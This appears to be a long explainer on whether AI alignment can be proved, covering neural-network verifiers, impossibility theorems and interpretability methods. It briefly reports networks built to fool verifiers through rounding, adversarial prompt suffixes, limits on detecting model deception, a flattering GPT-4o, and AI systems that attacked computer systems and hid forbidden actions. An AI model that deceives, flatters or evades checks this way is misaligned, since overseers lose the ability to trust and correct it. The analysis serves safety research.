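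An older method, from Aounon Kumar and colleagues in 2023, protects a chatbot with a filter for harmful requests. The filter checks the user's prompt and also every version of it with up to, say, 20 words removed from the end. If an attacker adds 20 words of gibberish to the end of a harmful request, one of those versions is the original request, so the filter will catch the attack if it would have caught the request alone. The proof applies to the prompts that users type, and it holds whatever model is behind the filter. But it doesn't help with a harmful request that the filter would have missed without the gibberish.

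The sentence classifiers in the competition are another borderline case. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that classifies those numbers. Moonshot's Kimi-K3.1-Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 20,000 times the size of VGG-16 or GPT-2. Memory is one obstacle to verifying models that large, since verifiers usually have to fit their calculations on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced peak memory use by about a third by splitting the parameters across two processors, but other parts of the calculation then took up most of the memory.

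### Proofs and real arithmetic

Most of these proofs treat a network as a function on exact numbers, but computers round. A common format keeps about seven significant digits. In that format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 1 if the computer adds the 1 last. If it adds the 1 first, the sum rounds back to 100,000,000 and the result is 0. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order.

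In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) attacked verifiers by building networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently depending on the result. Every verifier they tested could approve such a network even though it violated the verified property in use. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a network by accident, but someone who supplies a network for certification might have a reason to build one.

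Some researchers now limit their claims accordingly. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates apply to the network in exact arithmetic, "not to a deployed float32 network". The competition's judges run each counterexample on one fixed version of the software, and they concede that borderline cases may give different results on other setups. Rounding causes the same problem in a hand-written program that adds many fractions. This is another case of Fetzer's gap between a model and a physical machine. A verifier could close part of the gap by modelling how one particular computer rounds, but this would take much more computation.

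### The missing formula

Proving a language model aligned would take more than faster verifiers, because someone also has to state the property to be proved. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, point out that properties are harder to define for systems that generate text or images than for those that assign labels. The proofs described here concern numerical properties, either that a score stays below a limit or that one output stays larger than another. Most are also local, meaning they cover only inputs close to one example.

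Proofs that an image classifier is robust are local because nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Researchers instead start from a photograph that a person has labelled and prove that tiny changes to it don't affect the network's answer. The proof doesn't cover a photograph of a different pedestrian. This limit has little to do with training, since a programmer who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand would have no formula either. The lack of a formula is a large part of why engineers train networks for such jobs.

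"Does not deceive" is even harder to specify. A first attempt at a definition might be that the model never outputs a statement it takes to be false in order to make the reader believe it. A verifier would need formulas for what the model takes to be false, its purpose in making the statement, and what the reader will believe.

The difficulty with the first two comes largely from training. The author of a hand-written program that answers questions about train times can point to the timetable it uses, so "never print a departure time that differs from the timetable" is a usable specification. But nobody has labelled the place in a trained language model's parameters or activations, if there is one, that records what the model treats as true.

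The third formula would be missing for the timetable program too. Suppose it correctly prints that a train leaves at 9:15 but omits that the train no longer stops at the passenger's destination. Whether that misleads the passenger depends on what they wanted and already knew, and writing the program by hand doesn't provide a formula for either.

Developers could train a second network to score answers for deception, then try to prove that the first network's answers get low scores. This specification would be precise, but it would depend on another trained network, so a proof would cover only the deception that the second network detects.

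## Do impossibility theorems rule out proofs of alignment?

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that even if someone found a formula for deception that made "never deceives" a precise specification, there would be no reliable way to certify the systems that meet it. They draw on theorems about computer programs in general, some from the 1930s, which apply to trained and hand-written programs alike.

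### Rice's theorem

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a predictor existed, a program could run it on its own code and then do the opposite of the prediction.

Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1951 to almost every question about what programs do. Suppose a checker could read any program and correctly decide whether it ever prints a negative taxi fare. To find out whether some program A stops on an input *i*, we write a new program with two steps:

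1. Run A on *i* and discard its output.
2. Print a fare of −€1.

If A stops, the new program prints a negative fare, and if A runs forever, it never reaches step 2. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether A stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every A, so the checker can't exist.

The same argument works for any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. Step 2 needs a program that differs in this property from one that runs forever without printing anything. If "aligned" is a precise property of behaviour, Rice's theorem applies to it. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than a hundred lines.

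It also follows that, for any fixed, reliable set of axioms, some safe programs have no proof of safety. This is a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If a program can print a negative fare, we will eventually catch it by running it on more and more inputs for longer and longer. If every program that never does so had a proof of this from the axioms, we could search for a violation and a proof at the same time. One of the searches would succeed, which would give us the impossible checker.

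### One threshold and two systems

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no checker can be sound, complete and fast at once when alignment covers an open-ended range of inputs. A sound checker never approves a misaligned system, and a complete one never rejects an aligned system. A fast checker's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal's example is a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 per cent of the range, which means θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A checker that tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same answers from both, so it must give both the same verdict. It therefore either approves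 the misaligned system, which makes it unsound, or rejects the aligned one, which makes it incomplete.

More queries reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Any *n* queries leave a gap at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned thresholds falls in the middle of that gap, a sound checker must reject every aligned system in the lower half, a range at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide. This range is at least 0.05 wide for nine queries and 0.0005 for 999.

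Developers can still have any two of the properties:

| What the checker keeps | Example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Reluplex, which splits a network into cases | It can take exponentially long |
| Sound and fast | Interval bound propagation | It fails to approve some good networks |
| Complete and fast | Approving every system | It approves misaligned systems too |

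Agarwal wants anyone making a safety claim to state which property they gave up and what the remaining assurance covers. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. OpenAI measured this on its own test prompts, so the result guarantees nothing about the model's behaviour on other prompts.

### Checkers that read the parameters

Agarwal's argument about the gap is based on the number of queries a checker makes, but Agarwal defines a checker as receiving the system itself. In the threshold example, a checker could read θ and compare it with 0.05, which would be sound, complete and fast. Even a checker limited to queries could do almost as well if it knew the specification. A single query at 0.05 returns 1 exactly when θ is below 0.05, so the checker would wrongly reject only a system whose threshold is exactly 0.05. Agarwal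 avoids this in the bound by placing the boundary after the checker has chosen its queries.

A checker that reads the parameters can cover infinitely many inputs with a finite amount of arithmetic, as the proof about taxi fares did. Agarwal's experiment used such a checker, interval bound propagation, on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs that was trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. It certified regions covering up to 49 per cent of the square, but none of the larger ones. A better checker could close this gap, which Agarwal presents as one that finite evidence must leave. Each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines cut a square into at most 529 pieces. The network is a linear formula on each piece, so a laptop could check every piece in a moment and either prove the property for the whole square or find a counterexample.

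If P ≠ NP, the three-way conflict still holds despite this objection, because Agarwal also derives it from the NP-completeness of checking ReLU networks. Agarwal's further claim, that the limit on queries would remain even if P = NP, is true only for checkers that can't see inside the system, such as a customer who uses a model through a website. Agarwal also applies Rice's theorem to transformers, but accepts that it doesn't strictly cover deployed language models, which have fixed context windows (limits on how much text they can read at once) and finite numerical precision.

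### Long texts, random records and self-modification

Other theorems add different kinds of obstacles. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a result specific to transformers from *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025). The result concerns a simplified transformer in which each attention head attends only to the highest-scoring position. Real attention heads spread their attention more widely, although *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) notes that they often concentrate on very few positions.

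Bergsträßer and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. A small transformer can check that a text counts correctly from 0000 to 1111, because it only has to compare each number with the one before. By arranging such counts in rows, they built transformers whose size grows only as a power of *n*, but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. For *n* = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸ symbols. In the worst case, the memory needed to decide whether a transformer accepts any text grows exponentially with the transformer's size, whether or not P = NP. But these hard cases involve texts far longer than any real model can read. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that can't hold such large counters and may be easier to verify.

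*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) describes a limit that no amount of computing power would overcome. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so it is low for a million zeros and usually very high for a million random digits. Hasan considers records of single decisions, each containing an input, an output and a policy. He shows that, for any fixed set of axioms and any large enough *n*, nobody can prove a statement of the form "this record complies with its policy and has complexity above *n*". If such a proof existed, a program much shorter than *n* could search for one and print the record it mentions, so that record's complexity would be below *n*, contradicting the statement.

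The obstacle to proving the statement is its claim about complexity, not its claim about compliance. Suppose a policy requires a positive fare, and a record contains a fare of €7 followed by a million random digits. Anyone can confirm that the record complies by reading the fare, even if nobody can prove how complex the digits are. So the theorem doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that some complex records comply but can't be certified as compliant. Hasan also recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each decision, which would be pointless if compliance were unprovable.

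*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) also covers systems that rewrite themselves. If a rewriting rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, then under some technical conditions no procedure can tell for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate.

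The theorem proves less than that. A taxi company could retrain its pricing model every night but never change a final line of code that turns negative fares into zero. The system would compute something new every day, but we could prove today that it will never quote a negative fare.

### One system with its own proof

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right verdict on every program. An engineer needs the right verdict on only one program, and can choose which program to build. The theorem applies to hand-written code too, yet programmers have proved the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler correct. Programmers who want a proof avoid writing code that would be hard to prove correct. For example, a program that keeps contacting a server until it gets an answer might run forever. If the programmer allows ten attempts of at most a minute each, the program will stop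 within about ten minutes, whatever the server does.

Real models are also finite. If a language model reads at most 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, it has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. A checker could in principle try them all, so the question is decidable, but there are far too many to try in practice. The limits that matter for such a model concern the computing time and memory needed in the worst case, and they don't determine how hard a particular network is to check.

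Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker can determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but objects that this doesn't give a guarantee for all finite systems. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can decide, for every logical statement, whether it is true in all finite structures. This result, too, only rules out a procedure that works for every statement. Mathematicians routinely prove particular statements about all finite cases, such as that a sorting program works on lists of every length.

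### Machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but stress that it concerns arbitrary systems. Engineers can start with a few components proved to have the desired property, then combine them only in ways that preserve it. They can build infinitely many systems this way, each with a proof that it has the property. Melo and colleagues therefore want alignment to come from a system's architecture instead of from attempts to correct a finished model.

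Their simplest construction pairs an opaque network with a "judge", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If the judge rejects the network's output, the system replaces it with one that the judge accepts. For taxi fares, the judge rejects negative fares, and the system replaces them with zero. Every output of the combined system is then acceptable to the judge.

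This works only if the network finishes, because otherwise the judge has nothing to assess. An ordinary network always finishes, since it performs a fixed number of operations. But an AI agent that calls a model in a loop might not, so Melo and colleagues would limit the number of steps or force the agent into a final state. Halting lets a checker decide whether a system is aligned, but they acknowledge that it doesn't make the system aligned.

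A general method for deciding whether halting programs are safe must also limit their inputs. Consider a program that takes a number *n*, runs program A for *n* steps, and prints a fare of −€1 if A has stopped and €1 if not. This program always halts, but it avoids negative fares for every *n* only if A never stops, so deciding whether it is safe would solve Turing's halting problem. Melo and colleagues avoid this by fixing the length of the input. With *L* bits there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, which a checker could try one by one, given enough time.

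They do not explain how to write a judge that recognises deception or harm, so a formula for these concepts is still missing. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) argues that any specification of a concept as ambiguous as harm will be incomplete, and proposes physical safety limits that hold whatever the software does.

### Classifiers and proof checkers

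*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares two ways to judge the changes that an AI system repeatedly proposes to its own parameters. One is a classifier that has learned from examples, and the other is a program that approves only changes it can prove safe.

Suppose a classifier scores each proposed change. The scores of safe and unsafe changes are normally distributed with the same spread, and safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average. If we want to expect at most one mistake in a million proposals, an unsafe change may pass with a probability of one in a million. The pass mark must then be 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score, or 3.75 above the average safe score. Only about 87 in a million safe changes score that high. A proof checker that can recognise half of the safe changes would accept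 500,000 in a million of them, and no unsafe changes.

Scrivens's proof checker starts from parameters known to be safe by some margin *m*. If moving the parameters by a distance *d* can change the relevant behaviour by at most *L* × *d*, every move shorter than *m*/*L* is safe. Scrivens tried this on GPT-2 with 147,456 adjustable parameters. "Safe" meant that the model's text-prediction error stayed below twice its starting value, so the experiment didn't test alignment. All 50 random changes within the permitted distance were safe. This doesn't prove that every such change is safe, because Scrivens estimated *L* from sample changes. As test evidence, 50 successes only put the failure rate below about 6 per cent, by the rule of three. Scrivens reports proved limits only for smaller cases, with up to 17,408 parameters.

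The distance check does better because someone has identified a region that contains no unsafe changes. Calling it a verifier doesn't explain its advantage, since it is also a yes-or-no test on a proposed change. Scrivens assumes that a classifier's measurements never isolate such a region, and says that the impossibility result doesn't apply where they do. The comparison therefore illustrates the value of having a proof, but doesn't show how to find one for a language model.

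### Networks that arrive without a proof

Rice's theorem leaves room for proofs about particular programs such as seL4, but sceptics can still doubt that this helps with trained networks. Programmers who can't prove that a loop stops can rewrite it, whereas gradient descent keeps whatever reduces the error, whether or not anyone can prove anything about the result. Ordinary training doesn't supply a proof about the network or make it likely that a short one exists. Anyone verifying the network is therefore in much the same position as the checker in Rice's theorem, which must give a verdict on whatever program it receives.

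This is the best argument for taking the worst case seriously, but it isn't a theorem about trained networks. The networks in these papers that are hardest to verify are hard because people built logic puzzles or enormous counters into them. Verifiers have proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which nobody trained to be easy to verify. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify if they accept some loss of accuracy. None of this establishes how hard a typical language model would be to verify.

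The worst case matters more when the person checking a network doesn't trust its supplier. Cryptographic results show that some hidden behaviour can escape any efficient inspection.

### Yampolskiy and Großmann

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubts proofs for a broader reason. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), he points out that whoever checks a proof can make a mistake, so someone has to check the checker, and so on without end. More checking makes the proof more likely to be right, but never certain. He concludes that AI is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe".

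Yampolskiy notes that the same regress affects all of mathematics. The regress rules out certainty, but a guarantee only needs to hold under stated assumptions, and one of these can be that the proof checker works. Yampolskiy also expects probabilistic methods to provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

Yampolskiy also proposes that the more capable a system is, the less likely anyone is to be able to predict, control or verify it. On episode 233 of the podcast *The Great Simplification*, he discusses verification alongside unpredictability, unexplainability and uncontrollability. The 2016 paper quotes Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, as saying that if a system can behave in truly unexpected ways, "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe". But a system can be unpredictable in one respect and verifiable in another. Deep Blue's engineers couldn't foresee its moves,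 yet they could in principle have proved that every move would be legal. They could have used the rules of chess as the specification for that proof, but no comparable specification exists for alignment.

Großmann accepts that the complexity results concern worst cases and that developers may be able to achieve narrow, well-specified aims. Großmann still thinks worst cases are the right standard for a general guarantee, because even rare failures add up over millions of uses.

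Großmann's other objections don't depend on how hard verification is. People disagree about values and change their minds, partly under the influence of AI systems, so there may be no fixed set of values to prove a system aligned with. Systems that are each acceptable can also do harm together. If thousands of AI agents each send a permitted application to a public office, they can overwhelm staff who are used to applications written by people. A proof about each agent wouldn't prevent this unless its specification covered their combined effect. Großmann therefore wants more effort put into monitoring how AI affects society and making institutions more resilient, and treats technical alignment as one of several forms of risk control.

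## Can researchers work out a network's design after training?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a trained network's computations from its parameters and activations. They might, for example, find where a language model records what it treats as true, which a proof about deception would need. If they succeeded completely, the sceptic's second premise, that nobody knows why trained networks work, would be false.

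### Three features in two neurons

The natural place to start is the neuron, a unit whose output is one of a layer's activations. Early researchers found neurons in image networks that responded to cars, and traced how those neurons took input from others that responded to wheels. Amodei recalls that in language models, the vast majority of neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

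The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a pattern inside the network that represents something, such as "this text is in French". The network can store the extra features by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must record whether a text is in French, whether it is about football and whether it contains computer code. Picture a clock face on which the first neuron's activation is the distance to the right of the centre and the second neuron's is the distance above it. French can be an arrow pointing to 12 o'clock, football an arrow to 4 o'clock and code an arrow to 8 o'clock. If a text has several features, the network adds their arrows. A later layer reads a feature by measuring how far the activations extend along its arrow, and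 a ReLU turns negative readings into zero:

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | French reading | Football reading | Code reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Football | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Code | −0.87 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and football | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that occurs alone can be recovered perfectly. Two features that occur together weaken each other, and a French article about football that contains code looks the same as a text with none of these three features. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. The second neuron's activation changes with all three features, so it has no single meaning that someone could find by studying it alone.

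Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, they stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

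### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Given the activations *x*, it calculates a strength *f*ᵢ for each feature in the dictionary, zero for most of them. It then multiplies each feature's direction *d*ᵢ by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction *x̂*. In a common version, which *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) sets out, training minimises

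loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for each active feature, equal to the feature's strength times the length of its direction, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

The clock face shows how the penalty on total strength separates features. A dictionary with the directions up, down, left and right can reconstruct every text in the table exactly, but it needs 0.87 of "right" and 0.5 of "down" for football, a total of 1.37. A dictionary with arrows at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock needs only one arrow for football, at a strength of 1. If most texts have just one of the features, training will favour the second dictionary, even though nobody has specified the features in advance.

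Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating". When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, 30 million is at most about 3 per cent of them.

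Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how much of the variation in the activations it reproduces, but this can be misleading. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) examined a layer of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B in which 99.9 per cent of the variation lies along a single direction. This is caused by a few enormous activations that can be much the same whatever the text. Autoencoders reproduce that direction almost perfectly, so they scored 99.96 per cent overall while missing 33 per cent of the remaining variation. When Delisle and Tan handled the dominant direction separately, the missing share fell by about a third.

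They also trained autoencoders several times on the same activations from different random starting points. If the features were the network's real parts, each run should produce the same ones. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that most affected the output in one run had no close match in another. The dominant direction caused much of this mismatch, and after the correction at least 73 per cent of the top 50 recurred in the affected models. Across whole dictionaries, though, still only 44 to 68 per cent of features recurred, so a list of features partly reflects the autoencoder's random starting point.

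### From Dallas to Austin

To explain how a network gets from one feature to the next, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced several in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

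Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method:

1. Train a replacement for the model's neurons, made of up to 30 million features of which only a few hundred are active at each word.
2. Run the replacement on the prompt and add back whatever it got wrong at each layer, so that the final output matches the original model's.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one.
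4. Discard the features that had little influence on the answer, and group similar ones by hand.

In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". There is also a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes.

The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would still have answered "Austin".

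This is good evidence that the Texas step exists and affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the diagram includes everything important. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also doesn't explain why the model draws on some earlier words and not others. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, it traced the answer "B" back to the letter in the list of options, but it didn't explain how the model had picked out 1945.

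### Taking the parameters apart

Autoencoders and replacement models imitate a network's activations, so they can match the network on familiar texts but work differently inside. In May 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published a method that divides up the network's own parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed the 24 matrices (grids of parameters) inside its layers, which together contain about 28 million parameters, but left out the parameters that turn words into activations and back.

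Each part of the decomposition measures how strongly the activations point in one direction and adds a proportional amount of another direction. The parts, plus a small remainder, sum exactly to the original parameters. The method looks for a set of parts in which only a few matter at any one position in the text. It ended up using about 10,000 parts, and on average 205 of them mattered at each position.

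Removing several parts of a network at once can make them seem unimportant if their effects cancel out. Suppose one part of a taxi-fare model adds €5 to every fare and another subtracts €5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes every fare. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the output to stay nearly the same whichever combination of supposedly unimportant parts they remove. There are too many combinations to test them all, so during training an automatic search looks for the ones that change the output most.

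When all the parts run together without the remainder, they predict text as well as the original model did after 82 per cent of its training computation. When only the parts marked as important for each word run, the figure is between 8 and 12 per cent. The gap looks smaller when measured by average prediction error, which rises from 2.71 to about 3, because models improve slowly late in training. For comparison, the figure was 10 per cent when researchers replaced just one layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder with 16 million features.

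A simple explanation of a network's output can be incomplete. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts of the model that raise this to 0.90 when they run alone. One group of these parts carries the information that a princess is female, and another responds to the verb and favours a pronoun. But when the search chose which of the other parts to leave running, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005, because the six parts promote "her" but don't suppress the computations that lead to other words. A circuit of 150 parts kept the probability at 0.44 under the same test, but nobody has fully explained what those parts do.

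Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one part by hand to make the model complete emoticons with an "o". The edit worked, but ordinary training on 947 examples taught the model to do the same with fewer side effects, even though the researchers had picked a task that suited their method.

### Completeness

To guarantee that a model won't deceive anyone, researchers would need an explanation of its network complete enough that no unexplained part could cause deception. Finding a deceptive circuit would be strong evidence of a problem, but a search that finds none proves little if most of the network is still unexplained.

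*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* discusses Wang and colleagues' test of whether a proposed circuit is complete. Researchers remove the same parts from the circuit and from the whole network, then compare how the two behave. Suppose a building has two smoke detectors connected to one alarm, but the wiring diagram shows only the first. Someone using the diagram would correctly predict that smoke will set off the alarm. They would also predict that the alarm will stay silent if the first detector is removed, but it would still ring, which shows that the diagram is incomplete. A circuit passes the test only if it matches the network for every set of parts that could be removed, and 150 parts have about 10⁴⁵ such sets.

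An explanation of a network can support a guarantee without accounting for its exact outputs, but only if researchers can limit the largest effect of whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose a network sets taxi fares, and researchers prove that the part they understand never produces a fare below €1. If the rest never changes a fare by more than 50 cents, no fare can be negative. But if they know only that the rest changes fares by one cent on average, it could take €10 off one ride in a thousand and leave the others unchanged, and some fares could then be negative. Most of the published figures are averages, so they don't provide the limit a guarantee needs.

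Even the average errors are large. Ameisen and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 11.5 per cent for a smaller model with 18 layers. The smaller model's replacement model chose the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones.

The errors aren't evenly spread either. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but almost all the activity on the scrambled words was unexplained, and they could not trace the source of the refusal. The explanation was therefore weakest on the kind of unusual prompt that attackers use.

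The parameter method gives a more direct measure of the worst case. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the original model's predictions with those of the decomposed model, using a score that is zero when they agree. After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations of parts to remove, the score was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. Removing parts that the method marks as unimportant can therefore change the output drastically. A defender can reply that nobody removes parts from a model in ordinary use, and that a long enough search will exploit random noise in parts that do almost nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues accept some of this, but they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. Their model is also about 40,000 times smaller than Moonshot's Kimi-K3.1-Pro.

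### How far can interpretability go?

In 2025, Amodei bet on reliable diagnosis through an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Anthropic set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In one trial, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. A check-up that detects most problems would be very useful, but it could still miss some, so Amodei could win his bet without anyone being able to guarantee alignment.

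In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky describes applauding when Transluce's researchers found the source of the "9.11 is bigger than 9.9" error. He had never seen anyone directly debug a language model's thought. The researchers had collected the texts that most strongly activated each position in the network and trained another AI model to summarise them in English. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that having these summaries for millions of positions is different from knowing everything that one position means. Deep Blue's engineers, by contrast, knew that each number meant only one thing.

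Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate that the field is at most a fiftieth of the way to where it needs to be is a guess on an undefined scale, so no experiment can confirm it. Their "nothing else" criticism is more useful because it applies the completeness standard to a single number, and the measured errors show that researchers don't meet that standard. Yudkowsky and Soares still support the research and would like someone to spend a billion dollars on it.

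Potts (2025) argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is a fair reply to the claim that understanding networks is impossible, but it doesn't show how long understanding them will take.

Potts concedes more on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its later training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis to find or fix the problem. Potts cited no clear safety success from interpretability. For now, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing to assess a model, while investing in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

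Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that current approaches would not produce a highly reliable way to find deceptive AI. The main problem Nanda saw was that researchers who find no deception can't tell whether they missed it, or whether understanding 99 per cent of a model would be enough. Nanda still wanted to use interpretability as one of several imperfect defences. The team had already cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, after simpler methods proved better at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar data. Later that year, the team gave up full reverse engineering as its main aim and turned to specific safety problems.

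Researchers might get around Nanda's difficulty by running only the parts of a model they understand. Bushnaq and colleagues' results suggest that this could greatly reduce performance, since running only the important parts of their small model undid about nine-tenths of its training. The reduced model might also be unsafe, because a feature may not mean quite what its label suggests, and parts that each make sense could still combine to do something nobody expected.

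The evidence from late 2026 mostly supports Nanda. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted its focus from fully understanding networks by decomposing them to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less from reading what it writes. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time.

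Such investigations provide some of the safety successes that Potts was missing. They are easier than a guarantee because the investigator only has to find the cause of a known incident, not show that the model has no other problems. In July, Anthropic published a technique with the same limit. Bergmann (2026) explains in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI* that the technique examines the "J-space", a subset of the patterns in Claude's internal computations that Anthropic compares to conscious thought. Reading this subset could reveal a harmful plan, but it can't rule out one elsewhere in the network.

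Neither team's change of direction proves that a complete explanation is impossible. AI systems already write many of the labels for features, and they may take over more of the work. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it may one day be enough for AI systems to understand the features, even if people can't.

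## Can an explanation of a network be turned into a proof or a numerical estimate?

Neel Nanda worried that interpretability researchers can't tell what their explanation of a network leaves out. One way to find out is to calculate something from the explanation, such as how often the network answers correctly, and compare the result with the network's measured performance. Some researchers want the calculation to be a proof, while others, chiefly at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, would accept a good estimate.

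### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues published *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of several numbers, and wrote 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving a lower bound on such a model's accuracy.

If a model takes four numbers, each from 0 to 63, it has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. With twenty numbers, there are about 10³⁶ inputs, far too many to run. A compact proof uses an explanation of the model to cover many inputs at once. These transformers mostly work by attending more to larger numbers and copying the numbers they attend to, so a proof can handle attention and copying separately.

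Suppose, as a simplification, that a model gives each number *n* a score of 3*n* plus a leftover that follows no pattern, and returns the number with the highest score. If every leftover lies between −1 and 1, a larger number always scores at least 3 − 2 = 1 higher than a smaller one. Checking that all 64 leftovers lie in this range therefore proves that the model is right on all 16.8 million inputs.

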